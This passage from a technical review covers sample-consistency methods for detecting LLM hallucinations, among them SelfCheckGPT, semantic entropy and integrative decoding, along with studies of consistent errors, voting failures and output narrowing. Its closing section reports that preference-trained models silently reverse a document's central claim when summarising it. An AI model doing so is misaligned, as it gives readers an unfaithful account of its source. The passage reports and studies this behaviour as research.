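| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Word counting | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Prompting | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

The scores for detecting wrong sentences are high partly because nearly three-quarters of the sentences were wrong. A harder test was to find the entirely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. Prompting scored 53.2 on this test, compared with 29.7 for random flagging. Replacing the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the score to 65.3, so the samples were a useful but imperfect substitute for a source. For whole passages, four samples did almost as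 well as 20, with a correlation of 0.76 instead of 0.78.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 as a measure of how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer. A program sorts the sampled answers to a question $x$ into groups by mutual entailment. The probability of a group $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and the entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

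$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked the closing date of Aldmoor's library, without seeing the article. Seven answers mean 30 June, two mean 12 March and one means 31 July. The entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

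The table compares this with other ways in which ten answers could divide.

| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.09 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

An even split between two dates has a lower entropy than the seven-two-one split, although each date has less support than the leading date in the seven-two-one split. The entropy is also calculated for the question as a whole, so it is 0.80 whether the text gives the date as 30 June, which seven samples support, or 31 July, which only one supports.

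The entropy also depends on how the answers are grouped. If one of the seven answers were only "in June", it would not entail "30 June", so it would form its own group and raise the entropy to 1.09 without any real disagreement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case, in which the program classed a model as uncertain about when a television service started because some samples gave the full date and others only the year.

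Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models, using questions from five datasets and ten samples per question. They left out the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes with them. On average, semantic entropy ranked a correct answer as more certain than an incorrect one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true.

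Resampling each sentence doesn't work well for longer texts, because one new version may describe a person's family and the next their profession. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answered every question three times, and they computed the entropy over those answers and the claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method found false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

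The method targets errors that change from one sample to the next. It misses mistakes the model makes consistently, as Farquhar acknowledged when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the results.

### How these methods do on newer models

Bouchard and colleagues compared the main approaches on five models from 2024 and 2025: two versions of Gemini 2.5, two of GPT-4o, plus one of Llama 4. Each model wrote an answer and ten further samples for each of 500 requests for biographies and 400 requests for facts about science and geography. The table shows how often the best version of each approach ranked a correct statement above an incorrect one, with ranges across the five models.

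| Approach | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim against whole samples | 72–79% | 67–72% |
| Position of each claim in a network | 73–80% | 66–72% |
| Answers to questions about each claim | 62–65% | 56–59% |
| Each sentence against whole samples | 65–72% | 57–67% |

One of the best methods for scoring claims was also the simplest. It uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that each sample implies the claim, then averages these probabilities. This is close to SelfCheckGPT's approach, but applied to claims instead of sentences. The version of semantic entropy for long texts uses the question-based approach, which did much worse.

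The weakness is in the questions. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, "What was her profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so the model's answers are likely to vary even if it knows all about her. "Was she an actor?" avoids this problem but gives the answer away. Bouchard and colleagues think the earlier study by Farquhar and colleagues got better results because it divided texts into larger pieces, which makes it easier to write questions with a single answer.

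Asking questions also takes a lot of computation. For a text with 25 claims, comparing the claims with ten samples takes ten requests for the samples, one to split the text, and 250 short entailment checks. Asking one question per claim takes 176 requests. Bouchard and colleagues recommend the simple comparison and say that five samples are usually enough. The comparison's scores are better for ranking claims than for estimating probabilities, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a claim has a 90% chance of being true.

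The network approach comes from *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024). It links each claim to every sample that entails it and measures how few links separate the claim from everything else in the network. If two claims have the same number of supporting samples, the one whose samples share more claims with the other samples ranks higher. On GPT-4's biographies with five samples, this method ranked true claims above false ones 84% of the time, compared with 81% for counting the supporting samples. With the newer models, Bouchard and colleagues found an advantage over counting of at most one percentage point.

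Instead of comparing samples, some detectors use the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on these numbers and found that they outperformed SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy on short questions in five languages. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SelfCheckGPT because the study used a version based on word counts rather than the stronger ones based on entailment or prompting.

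The classifiers also have to be trained on labeled examples of right and wrong answers. They did poorly when Datta and colleagues trained them on English and tested them on another language. In earlier tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a classifier of this kind ranked answers correctly only 69% of the time, and did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. Comparing samples requires no labeled examples, which is its main advantage on new subjects.

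### Merging the claims that recur

Once a program has counted how many samples support each claim, it can build a new text from the claims with the most support. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) describes a way to do this in four steps.

1. The model writes 50 answers to a question, and a program splits them into sentences.

2. The program groups sentences with similar embeddings.

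3. It discards every group with fewer sentences than a threshold, and keeps the longest sentence from each of the others.

4. The model combines these sentences into one answer.

When the answer to a question is a list, the program works with list items instead of sentences and outputs the surviving items directly. This gives the clearest results, because each item is either on the reference list or not. The table shows ChatGPT's results on QAMPARI, a set of such questions. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that are listed.

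| Answer | Items | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 5.2 | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| One sample without its infrequent items | 3.6 | 24.2% | 12.5% |
| The sample that agrees best with the others | 9.0 | 20.7% | 19.2% |
| Frequent items from all samples | 7.1 | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| As many items, chosen at random | 7.1 | 11.9% | 10.1% |

Merging the samples did better on both measures than choosing one, and it produced a shorter list. The chosen sample was long because its score was the sum of the support for all its items, which favors long lists. When Thirukovalluru and colleagues picked items at random instead of by frequency, precision fell by half, so an item's frequency helped indicate whether it was correct.

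For answers in full sentences, frequency mattered less. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the share of expected short answers found in the text rose from 37.1% for one sample to 39.1% for the best-agreeing sample and 44.1% for the merged text. But merging randomly chosen groups of sentences already reached 42.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from drawing on many samples, which made the answer nearly twice as long as a single sample. This measure also doesn't penalize false sentences.

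The advantage also varied with the model. On QUEST, a harder set of list questions, merging gave ChatGPT better precision and recall than choosing one sample, but the two methods performed about equally with Llama 2.

### Combining the samples while writing

Integrative Decoding, by Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, avoids splitting texts into claims. The program makes one prompt for each sample $r_j$. The prompt contains the original request $x$, the sample, and the request again. The model then reads all the prompts side by side, and the program picks the single next token that is most probable across them:

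$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y_t} \sum_{j} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, [x; r_j; x])$$

Every copy continues with the chosen token, so they all write the same text. Suppose there are four copies, each with one of the library summaries in its prompt, and the text so far ends in "will shut on". The copies with A, B and C might give "30" a probability of 0.9 and "12" a probability of 0.05, while the copy with D gives them 0.2 and 0.7. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so "30" gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.15 and "12" gets less than 0.0001, and the text continues with "30", the correct date. A copy can also give a high probability to a synonym of what its sample contains, so the combined probabilities reflect meaning as well as wording.

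Cheng and colleagues tested this on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the models were asked for five achievements of a computer scientist, 26.6% of Llama 3's statements were correct with greedy decoding and 42.0% with Integrative Decoding. Gemma 2 improved from 37.2% to 52.4%, and Llama 2 only from 16.2% to 17.3%. Even after the largest gains, about half or more of the statements were wrong. The method generally worked better with more samples, up to 16.

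Integrative Decoding also kept long answers detailed. On LongFact, which asks for descriptions that often exceed a thousand tokens, it raised Llama 3's precision from 90.0% to 92.2% and the number of true facts per answer from roughly 90 to 99. Three other methods, which had the model write a new answer from earlier samples or from facts extracted from them, produced only about 60 true facts per answer. Two of these methods used four samples, because more would not have fitted into one prompt, while Integrative Decoding used 16.

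With four samples per question, Integrative Decoding took 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding. Methods that check each claim with separate requests took more than 70 times as long. But Integrative Decoding requires control over how the model picks each token, which many commercial services don't offer.

### True details that few samples mention

A sample can lack a claim either because it contradicts the claim or because it covers other things. Counting the supporting samples does not distinguish these cases. The table gives an invented example in which a model has written 20 short biographies of a botanist who was born in Leeds in 1931 and kept bees.

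| Claim | True? | Samples that support it | Samples that contradict it | Samples that don't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Leeds | yes | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Born in 1931 | yes | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Born in 1913 | no | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Kept bees | yes | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Won a rowing medal | no | 2 | 0 | 18 |

The last three claims all have a score of 0.10. A threshold of 0.25 keeps the correct birthplace and year and removes both errors, but it also removes the claim about the bees. Drawing more samples doesn't solve this. If the model mentions the bees in 10% of its biographies, the claim has only about a 4% chance of appearing in at least five of 20 samples. With 200 samples, its share would be even more likely to be close to 10%.

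A score that counts only contradictions would no longer reject the claim about bees. It would still reject 1913, which 16 samples contradict, but it would give the claim about the rowing medal a perfect score because no other sample discusses rowing. Bouchard and colleagues tested both kinds of score, and the one that penalizes a claim when samples don't mention it separated true from false claims better for all five models and both subjects. On average, then, a claim that few samples mention is more likely to be false. Grading against Wikipedia may exaggerate this pattern, because a true detail that the article leaves out can count as an error.

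Direct questions could in principle distinguish the claim about the bees from the claim about the medal. If the model has learned about the bees, it should name them consistently when asked what the botanist kept, while its answers about the medal should vary. The long version of semantic entropy relies on this reasoning, but its poor results on newer models show how hard it is to write suitable questions automatically. The network approach can also distinguish the two claims, but only if one appears in samples that are more typical than those containing the other.

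Thirukovalluru and colleagues measured how many correct items a frequency threshold can discard. ChatGPT's 50 samples together contained 40.1% of the correct items on the QAMPARI lists, while the merged answers contained 20.5%, so the method discarded about half of the correct items the model had produced. Much of that loss is unavoidable without other evidence, because keeping every item would also keep every invented one.

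### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on whether an error or an omission does more harm. Thirukovalluru and colleagues found that raising the threshold increased precision and reduced recall on both sets of list questions. Bouchard and colleagues removed the less consistent half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, which raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%.

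The filter achieved that gain but also removed many true claims. Out of 100 claims, 72 were correct at the start. The filter left 50, of which about 45 were correct, so it removed about 23 false claims and 27 true ones.

Drawing claims from several samples makes the trade-off less severe. When Jiang and colleagues filtered claims from GPT-3.5 biographies, pooling five samples gave better results than using one if they wanted many claims, but the single biography reached a higher peak accuracy. With a suitable threshold, the filtered texts had up to 18% higher factual accuracy than greedy decoding for the same number of claims. A better score also helps. At 95% precision, the network score kept 70% more true claims than the best alternative because it distinguishes between claims that tie under simple counting.

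### Shorter texts and more generic ones

Consensus can shorten or lengthen a text, depending on how a program uses it. Removing sentences that were rare across samples shortened single ChatGPT answers by about a quarter on ASQA and a fifth on ELI5, a set of questions from Reddit. Merging sentences from 50 samples made answers 80% longer than a single sample on ASQA and 57% longer on ELI5. Integrative Decoding also increased the number of true facts in long answers.

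A longer text can still be more generic if it contains only what most samples mention. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model listed the achievements of the computer scientist David Parnas. With greedy decoding, three of the five statements were wrong, including one that attributed to him a specific debugging technique he did not develop. All five statements from Integrative Decoding were correct, but several were broad, such as one about his emphasis on clear structure in software. This is a single case, but it fits the earlier finding that MBR decoding overuses common words in translation.

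Counting true claims doesn't measure this loss, because a commonplace claim counts as much as an important detail. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, propose a measure that could capture it. They collect facts from retrieved documents, rate how relevant and central each fact is, and calculate how much of the total importance an answer covers. They found that answers written without any consensus method covered the most important facts better than they covered the full set. If those facts are also the ones that recur across samples, a frequency threshold would mostly remove minor details, though a user who asks about an obscure person may want those details.

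A program can avoid the loss by marking doubtful claims instead of deleting them. Bouchard and colleagues warn that a filtered text is more accurate but looks more certain than it should, because the reader no longer sees which claims were doubtful. Their software therefore reports the original text with a score for every claim. A reader of the botanist's biography would see the claims about the bees and the rowing medal marked as doubtful, and could look them up.

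## When do most of the samples make the same mistake?

Comparing samples can expose an error only if some of the samples don't contain it. If all of a model's sampled biographies of one botanist give the same wrong birth year, that year gets the highest possible support, and a program that uses support to mark doubtful claims won't mark it. Nearly all measurements of such repeated errors come from questions with short answers, because a program can easily check whether two short answers are the same and whether they are right.

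### Counting repeated errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these errors self-consistent in *Too Consistent to Detect*. To test for them, they have the model answer a question by greedy decoding, then 15 more times at temperature 0.5. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same as it does. Two answers count as meaning the same if each entails the other. All other errors count as inconsistent.

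The definition of a self-consistent error is strict, and how many errors meet it depends on sampling settings such as temperature as well as on the model. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and a single other answer the rest of the time. All 15 samples would then give the more common answer only 21% of the time. If each answer is a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise that answer's probability to 98.8%, and all 15 samples would give it 83% of the time.

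Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 100 of each, the self-consistent share rises from a quarter to half.

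### Why disagreement can't reveal them

Tan and colleagues measured how often a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, counting ties as half. This measure is called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on SciQ. Both columns use the same number of wrong answers, so the difference between them doesn't come from one kind of error being rarer.

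| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's internal numbers, trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same classifier, trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance on self-consistent errors, which follows almost directly from their definition. When all the samples mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so a self-consistent error can tie with a right answer but can't have higher entropy than one. If 92% of the right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is half of 0.92, or 0.46. The measured AUROC can be slightly above 0.5 because the program draws a limited number of samples and sometimes groups them wrongly. Tan and colleagues measured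 values from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two datasets.

The other detectors use more than agreement, but they also do worse on self-consistent errors. The classifiers do best, while token probability is a poor guide because the model assigns a high probability to an answer that appears in every sample.

### How often high agreement is wrong

The largest study of this question is *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). Fifty-three graduate students each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025, for a total of 265,000 samples in 5,300 sets. Half of the sets were answers to questions from GPQA Diamond, a collection of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The other half were answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number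 from 0 to 999.

The table shows how often at least 80% of the samples in a set agreed on a GPQA question, and how often their shared answer was wrong. The ranges cover three groups of students who used the same model.

| Model | Sets with at least 80% agreement | Share of those sets that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 59% | 28% |
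| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

Samples from GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with each other most often, but high agreement was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The most frequent answer was wrong in 48% of the sets with high agreement, only slightly better than the 52% for all sets. For the remaining sets, the figure works out at about 65%.

Across models and prompts, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, and each model had a higher value on AIME. This fits the argument that errors scatter, since a whole-number question has many more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice one. But the two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of possible answers.

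A small follow-up with newer models found the same pattern. On 48 GPQA questions with 10 samples each, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

These questions are hard enough that the models often fail. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) studied questions that models mostly get right. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of finance questions, three multiple-choice and one that requires a calculation from financial tables. They compared the answer to each question with the answers to three altered versions, for example with reordered options, different wording or added irrelevant text, instead of resampling the same prompt. They scored consistency from 0 to 1.

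| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

An inconsistent answer here was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. But most answers were consistent, so 60% of all errors were consistent too. Accepting only consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. A stricter threshold would not help much, because in 78% of the remaining errors the model gave exactly the same wrong answer to every version.

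Consistent errors were most common among the calculation questions, where they made up 271 of 327 errors. A model can therefore repeat a mistake even without multiple-choice options. This reading of consistency doesn't fit questions that were altered to ask for the opposite of the original. Their right answers changed too, so a repeated answer may mean that the model overlooked the change.

### When voting lowers accuracy

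If most samples share an error, a vote selects that error even when some samples are right. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens by drawing 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

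Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Suppose that on two questions the right answer has a probability of 20% and one wrong answer has 50%, while on a third question the right answer has 40% and no other has more than 20%. A single sample is right 27% of the time on average. With enough samples, the vote is almost always wrong on the first two questions and right on the third, so the average rises to 33%. Voting loses 20 points on each of the first two questions but gains 60 on the third.

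Bahuguna's count includes questions where the right answer hardly ever appears, so the loss can only be tiny. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70. Llama's results are less surprising than Qwen's, because its single samples were barely more accurate than guessing among four options.

Agreement might still be useful if it showed when the most frequent answer is right. The table groups questions by how many samples gave the most frequent answer, and gives the share of questions in each group for which that answer was right.

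| Samples with the most frequent answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 34% | 30% |
| 50% to under 75% | 28% | 33% |
| 75% or more | 53% | 29% |

For Qwen, only the highest level of agreement was informative, and even then the answer was wrong nearly half the time. For Llama, agreement was not informative at any level. Each group has between 35 and 84 questions, so the small differences within Llama's column could easily be due to chance.

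Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide how many samples to draw. The program drew eight, accepted their most frequent answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise held a vote among 64. For Qwen, this reduced the average number of samples from 64 to 40, with an accuracy of 36.8%, compared with 36.9% for always voting among 64. Ding similarly found that stopping once enough samples agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% without changing the error rate. A program can therefore use agreement to judge when more samples would not change the result, even when it can't use agreement to judge whether the result is right.

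The probability a model assigns to its answer didn't help to choose among samples either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, the option it chose typically had at least 780 million times the probability of the next one. Among samples for the same question, right answers did not have larger margins over the next option than wrong ones. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning written before the answer had already determined it, so the probability at the end reflects only which answer that reasoning led to.

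### The chance that two wrong samples coincide

Agreement mixes two things, how often a model is right and how much its errors resemble each other. The collision index measures only the second. It is the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random from those for one question, give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

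Suppose a model gives the closing date of Aldmoor's library eight times. Two answers are right, and the six wrong ones are 12 March four times, 31 July once and 30 May once. The four matching answers form $4 \times 3 = 12$ of the $6 \times 5 = 30$ ordered pairs of wrong answers, so the index is 0.40. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers were the same and 0 if they all differed. For the two earlier questions with 40% accuracy, the long-run index is 0.17 where errors scatter and 0.72 where they concentrate.

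Two wrong samples are more likely to match by chance when there are fewer possible answers. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so errors spread evenly over them match a third of the time. With ten options the rate is one in nine, and for open questions it is close to zero. An index of 0.6 on GPQA, which has four options per question, therefore indicates less concentration than 0.6 on an open question.

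### What reasoning does to repeated errors

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They are hard to compare with models that don't, because the models usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this by using Qwen3, where reasoning can be turned on or off in the same model. He drew eight samples per question at temperature 0.6, using two sizes of the model and five sets of questions. The table gives the average collision index over questions with at least two wrong samples.

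| Questions | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, open answers | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME, open answers | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC, open answers | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond, four options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. Part of the rise could come from the choice of questions, since a reasoning model gets easy questions right and the rest may tend to produce a particular mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. One comparison had too few such questions, and the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124 (previously 0.133). The consistency of the rise is stronger evidence than any single result. Four of the ten original differences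 are too uncertain to rule out zero, and all of them come from two sizes of one model.

One might expect voting to help less when errors coincide more, and at first sight it does. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples raised the smaller model's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% without reasoning, but only from 94.8% to 96.4% with it. But the second model had much less room to improve. The share of the possible gain that voting captured is

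$$\frac{\text{accuracy with 8 samples} - \text{accuracy with 1}}{1 - \text{accuracy with 1}}$$

The share captured by voting was 32% without reasoning and 31% with it. For the larger model, the shares were 30% and 29%. Althoubi also compared four models with reasoning to four without, including the Qwen3 models in both modes. On MATH-500, the average share was 25% for both groups. On the other four sets, it was 16% with reasoning and 9% without.

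Althoubi explains this by saying that reasoning has two opposite effects. It makes errors coincide more, so they are harder to outvote, but it also leaves fewer questions on which the model is mostly wrong. In the same Qwen3 models, the share of questions with three or fewer correct samples out of eight fell from 37% to 14% on average with reasoning.

The first effect should show up on questions where one to three of the eight samples are right, since a vote can still pick the right answer there even though most samples are wrong. With the smaller Qwen3 model, the vote picked the right answer on 13% of these questions without reasoning and 7% with it. With the larger model, the figures were 20% and 15%. Both differences are in the expected direction, but Althoubi doesn't treat them as confirmation because so few questions qualify.

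Concentration among the samples makes agreement less useful for deciding which answers to trust. In the smaller model, the AUROC of agreement for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 when reasoning was on, and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other sets. The larger model showed similar falls. Reasoning reduced errors, but agreement was slightly worse at identifying those that remained.

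Althoubi also uses this concentration to explain why agreement was such a poor guide in Bahuguna's experiment. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's two models have no reasoning mode. The concentration of Qwen3's errors on GPQA was already well above the four-option baseline when reasoning was off.

### How much a favorite wrong answer explains

Samples could agree on a wrong answer because the model is very likely to give that answer to that question, or because something else makes the samples correlated. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used simulation to distinguish between these explanations.

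1. They took a set of samples whose most frequent answer was wrong.

2. From other sets for the same question, they estimated how often the model was right and how it divided its errors among the wrong answers.

3. They simulated many new sets by drawing every sample independently with those probabilities, and kept the sets in which a wrong answer won.

4. They divided the average agreement in the simulated sets by the agreement in the real ones.

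For example, if the real samples agree 90% of the time and the simulated ones 72%, the model's preferences explain 80% of the agreement. Zhang and colleagues applied this comparison to Ding's published data and to new samples from five open models. Preferences explained 81% to 93% of the agreement among the GPT-4.1 models' wrong answers on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME. For the open models, they explained essentially all of it on both benchmarks. When the simulation spread the GPT-4.1 models' errors evenly over the wrong answers, it reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement, so much of the agreement depends on the model giving one particular wrong answer to each question more often than the others.

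The part left over for GPT-4.1 may come from how Ding's students collected the data. Suppose half of the students' prompts always lead the model to one wrong answer and the other half always lead it to another. Every real set of samples would then agree completely, but a simulation based on the pooled preferences would split its samples between the two answers and produce agreement only a little above 50%. The open models answered a single fixed prompt, so their results can't be affected by differences between prompts.

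Zhang and colleagues found that differences between sets could more than account for the remainder on AIME. They can't confirm this explanation, because the GPT-4.1 and open-model data differ in both model and collection method. The explanation is consistent with samples from a single prompt being independent. The simulation takes the model's preferences as given, so it doesn't explain why a model favors a wrong answer.

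### Estimates that miss in the same direction

Samples can share an error without giving identical answers. If the true quantity is 1,000 and a model estimates 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000, the estimates differ, but all are far too high, and so is any average of them.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models and expressed each error in orders of magnitude, so that an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. They split the error of sample $k$ on question $j$ into three parts:

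$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average error over all questions, $c_j$ is the additional error that all its samples on question $j$ share, and $u_{jk}$ is the deviation of a single sample. If $A$ is the variance of the shared part and $B$ that of the deviations, the average of $N$ samples has an expected squared error of

$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}$$

More samples reduce only the last term, and for the median model the shared part accounted for 91% of the variance. Averaging 30 samples lowered the typical error by a median of 1.7%, whereas it would have lowered it by 74% to 79% if each model's samples had scattered evenly around the truth. Raising the temperature changed the error of the averages by about 1% at most.

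All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, as if their answers were pulled toward about a million. This tendency explained only 17% of the shared variance in the median model. Wrong entries in the answer key don't seem to be the main cause either, since an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič don't explain the rest.

### Misconceptions and attractive wrong options

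Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions common in the training data. This is plausible, because a model trained to reproduce human text should also reproduce mistakes people often make. But they present it as a conjecture, and none of these studies changed the training data to see whether the errors disappeared.

Ding's data provide some indirect evidence. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 made a confident error for every student who asked, even though the students wrote their own prompts. These errors therefore depend more on the question and the model than on the wording of the prompt. A misconception would have this effect, but so would a mistake in the answer key, and Ding notes that a few questions appear ambiguous or mislabeled.

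The options in a multiple-choice question can also lead samples to the same mistake. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible, which Bahuguna thinks makes harmful votes more common. The order of the options matters too. Ding put the options of 48 questions in two new random orders, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most frequent answers fell from 50% to 29%. Its most frequent answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, so some of the agreement depended on an option's letter rather than its content. The larger GPT-4.1 was more stable. Its most frequent answer had the same content for 56% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 39%.

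This bias toward certain positions doesn't apply to summaries, which have no lettered options. But the source can contain an attractive wrong answer, like the second date in the article about Aldmoor's library. Samples can also repeat an error when there are no options, as Tan and colleagues found in short written answers and Althoubi found in open mathematics problems.

### Training that narrows the output

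Further training after pretraining can make a model's samples more alike. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled 10 answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and grouped answers that shared many pairs of adjacent words. All 10 answers from Qwen3-14B fell into one group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for the base version of the model.

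Liu then compared stages of training in another model, Zephyr. The share of questions with a single group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after it learned to follow instructions from examples, and 4.0% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The size of the effect varies widely. Tulu 3, which had DPO and a further stage of training, had a single group on only 0.5% of the questions.

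The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. Across all 790 questions, comparing embeddings instead of word pairs raised the share of questions with a single group from 40% to 79%. Some of the difference between base and tuned models may also be stylistic, because base models often continue an answer in unpredictable ways. Liu's results show that later training made the answers more alike, and the groups include right answers as well as wrong ones.

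Training that narrows a model's range of answers can make an error harder to notice, even if the model's most likely answer stays the same. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 60% and further training raises it to 98%. A vote among many samples returns the same wrong answer either way. Before the training, about 40% of samples would differ from that answer, which would warn a user, but afterwards only about 2% would. The GPT-4.1 results fit this pattern, since the larger model's samples agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, but the larger model was no more accurate. Ding mentions later training as a possible cause but did not test it.

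### Memorized facts that override the source

In summarization, a model can repeat an error across samples because it has learned something that conflicts with the document. Suppose an article says that a treatment proved effective, but the model has learned that it doesn't work. If most of the model's summaries say that the treatment failed, consensus selects one of them, which is unfaithful to the article even if the treatment really doesn't work.

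Zahraei and colleagues documented such reversals using their pairs of documents that differ only in the central claim. The documents averaged 264 words and presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study, so the models had no obvious reason to distrust the source. On topics where models have no firm belief, such as open political questions, every model summarized at least 86.6% of the documents faithfully when asked directly. This suggests that the unfaithful summaries result from a conflict with what the model has learned rather than from difficulty with the documents.

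The reversals seem to depend on preference training as well as knowledge. After the largest Tulu 3 model had learned to follow instructions, it faithfully summarized 90.9% of the conflicting documents on safety-related topics and silently reversed the claim in 6.2%. After preference training with DPO, it summarized only 36.3% faithfully, and reversals rose to the 46.9% mentioned earlier. The model had presumably learned the relevant facts before either stage, so the preference training seems to have made it act on them. Zahraei and colleagues propose that this training penalized faithful summaries of harmful claims more than unfaithful ones.

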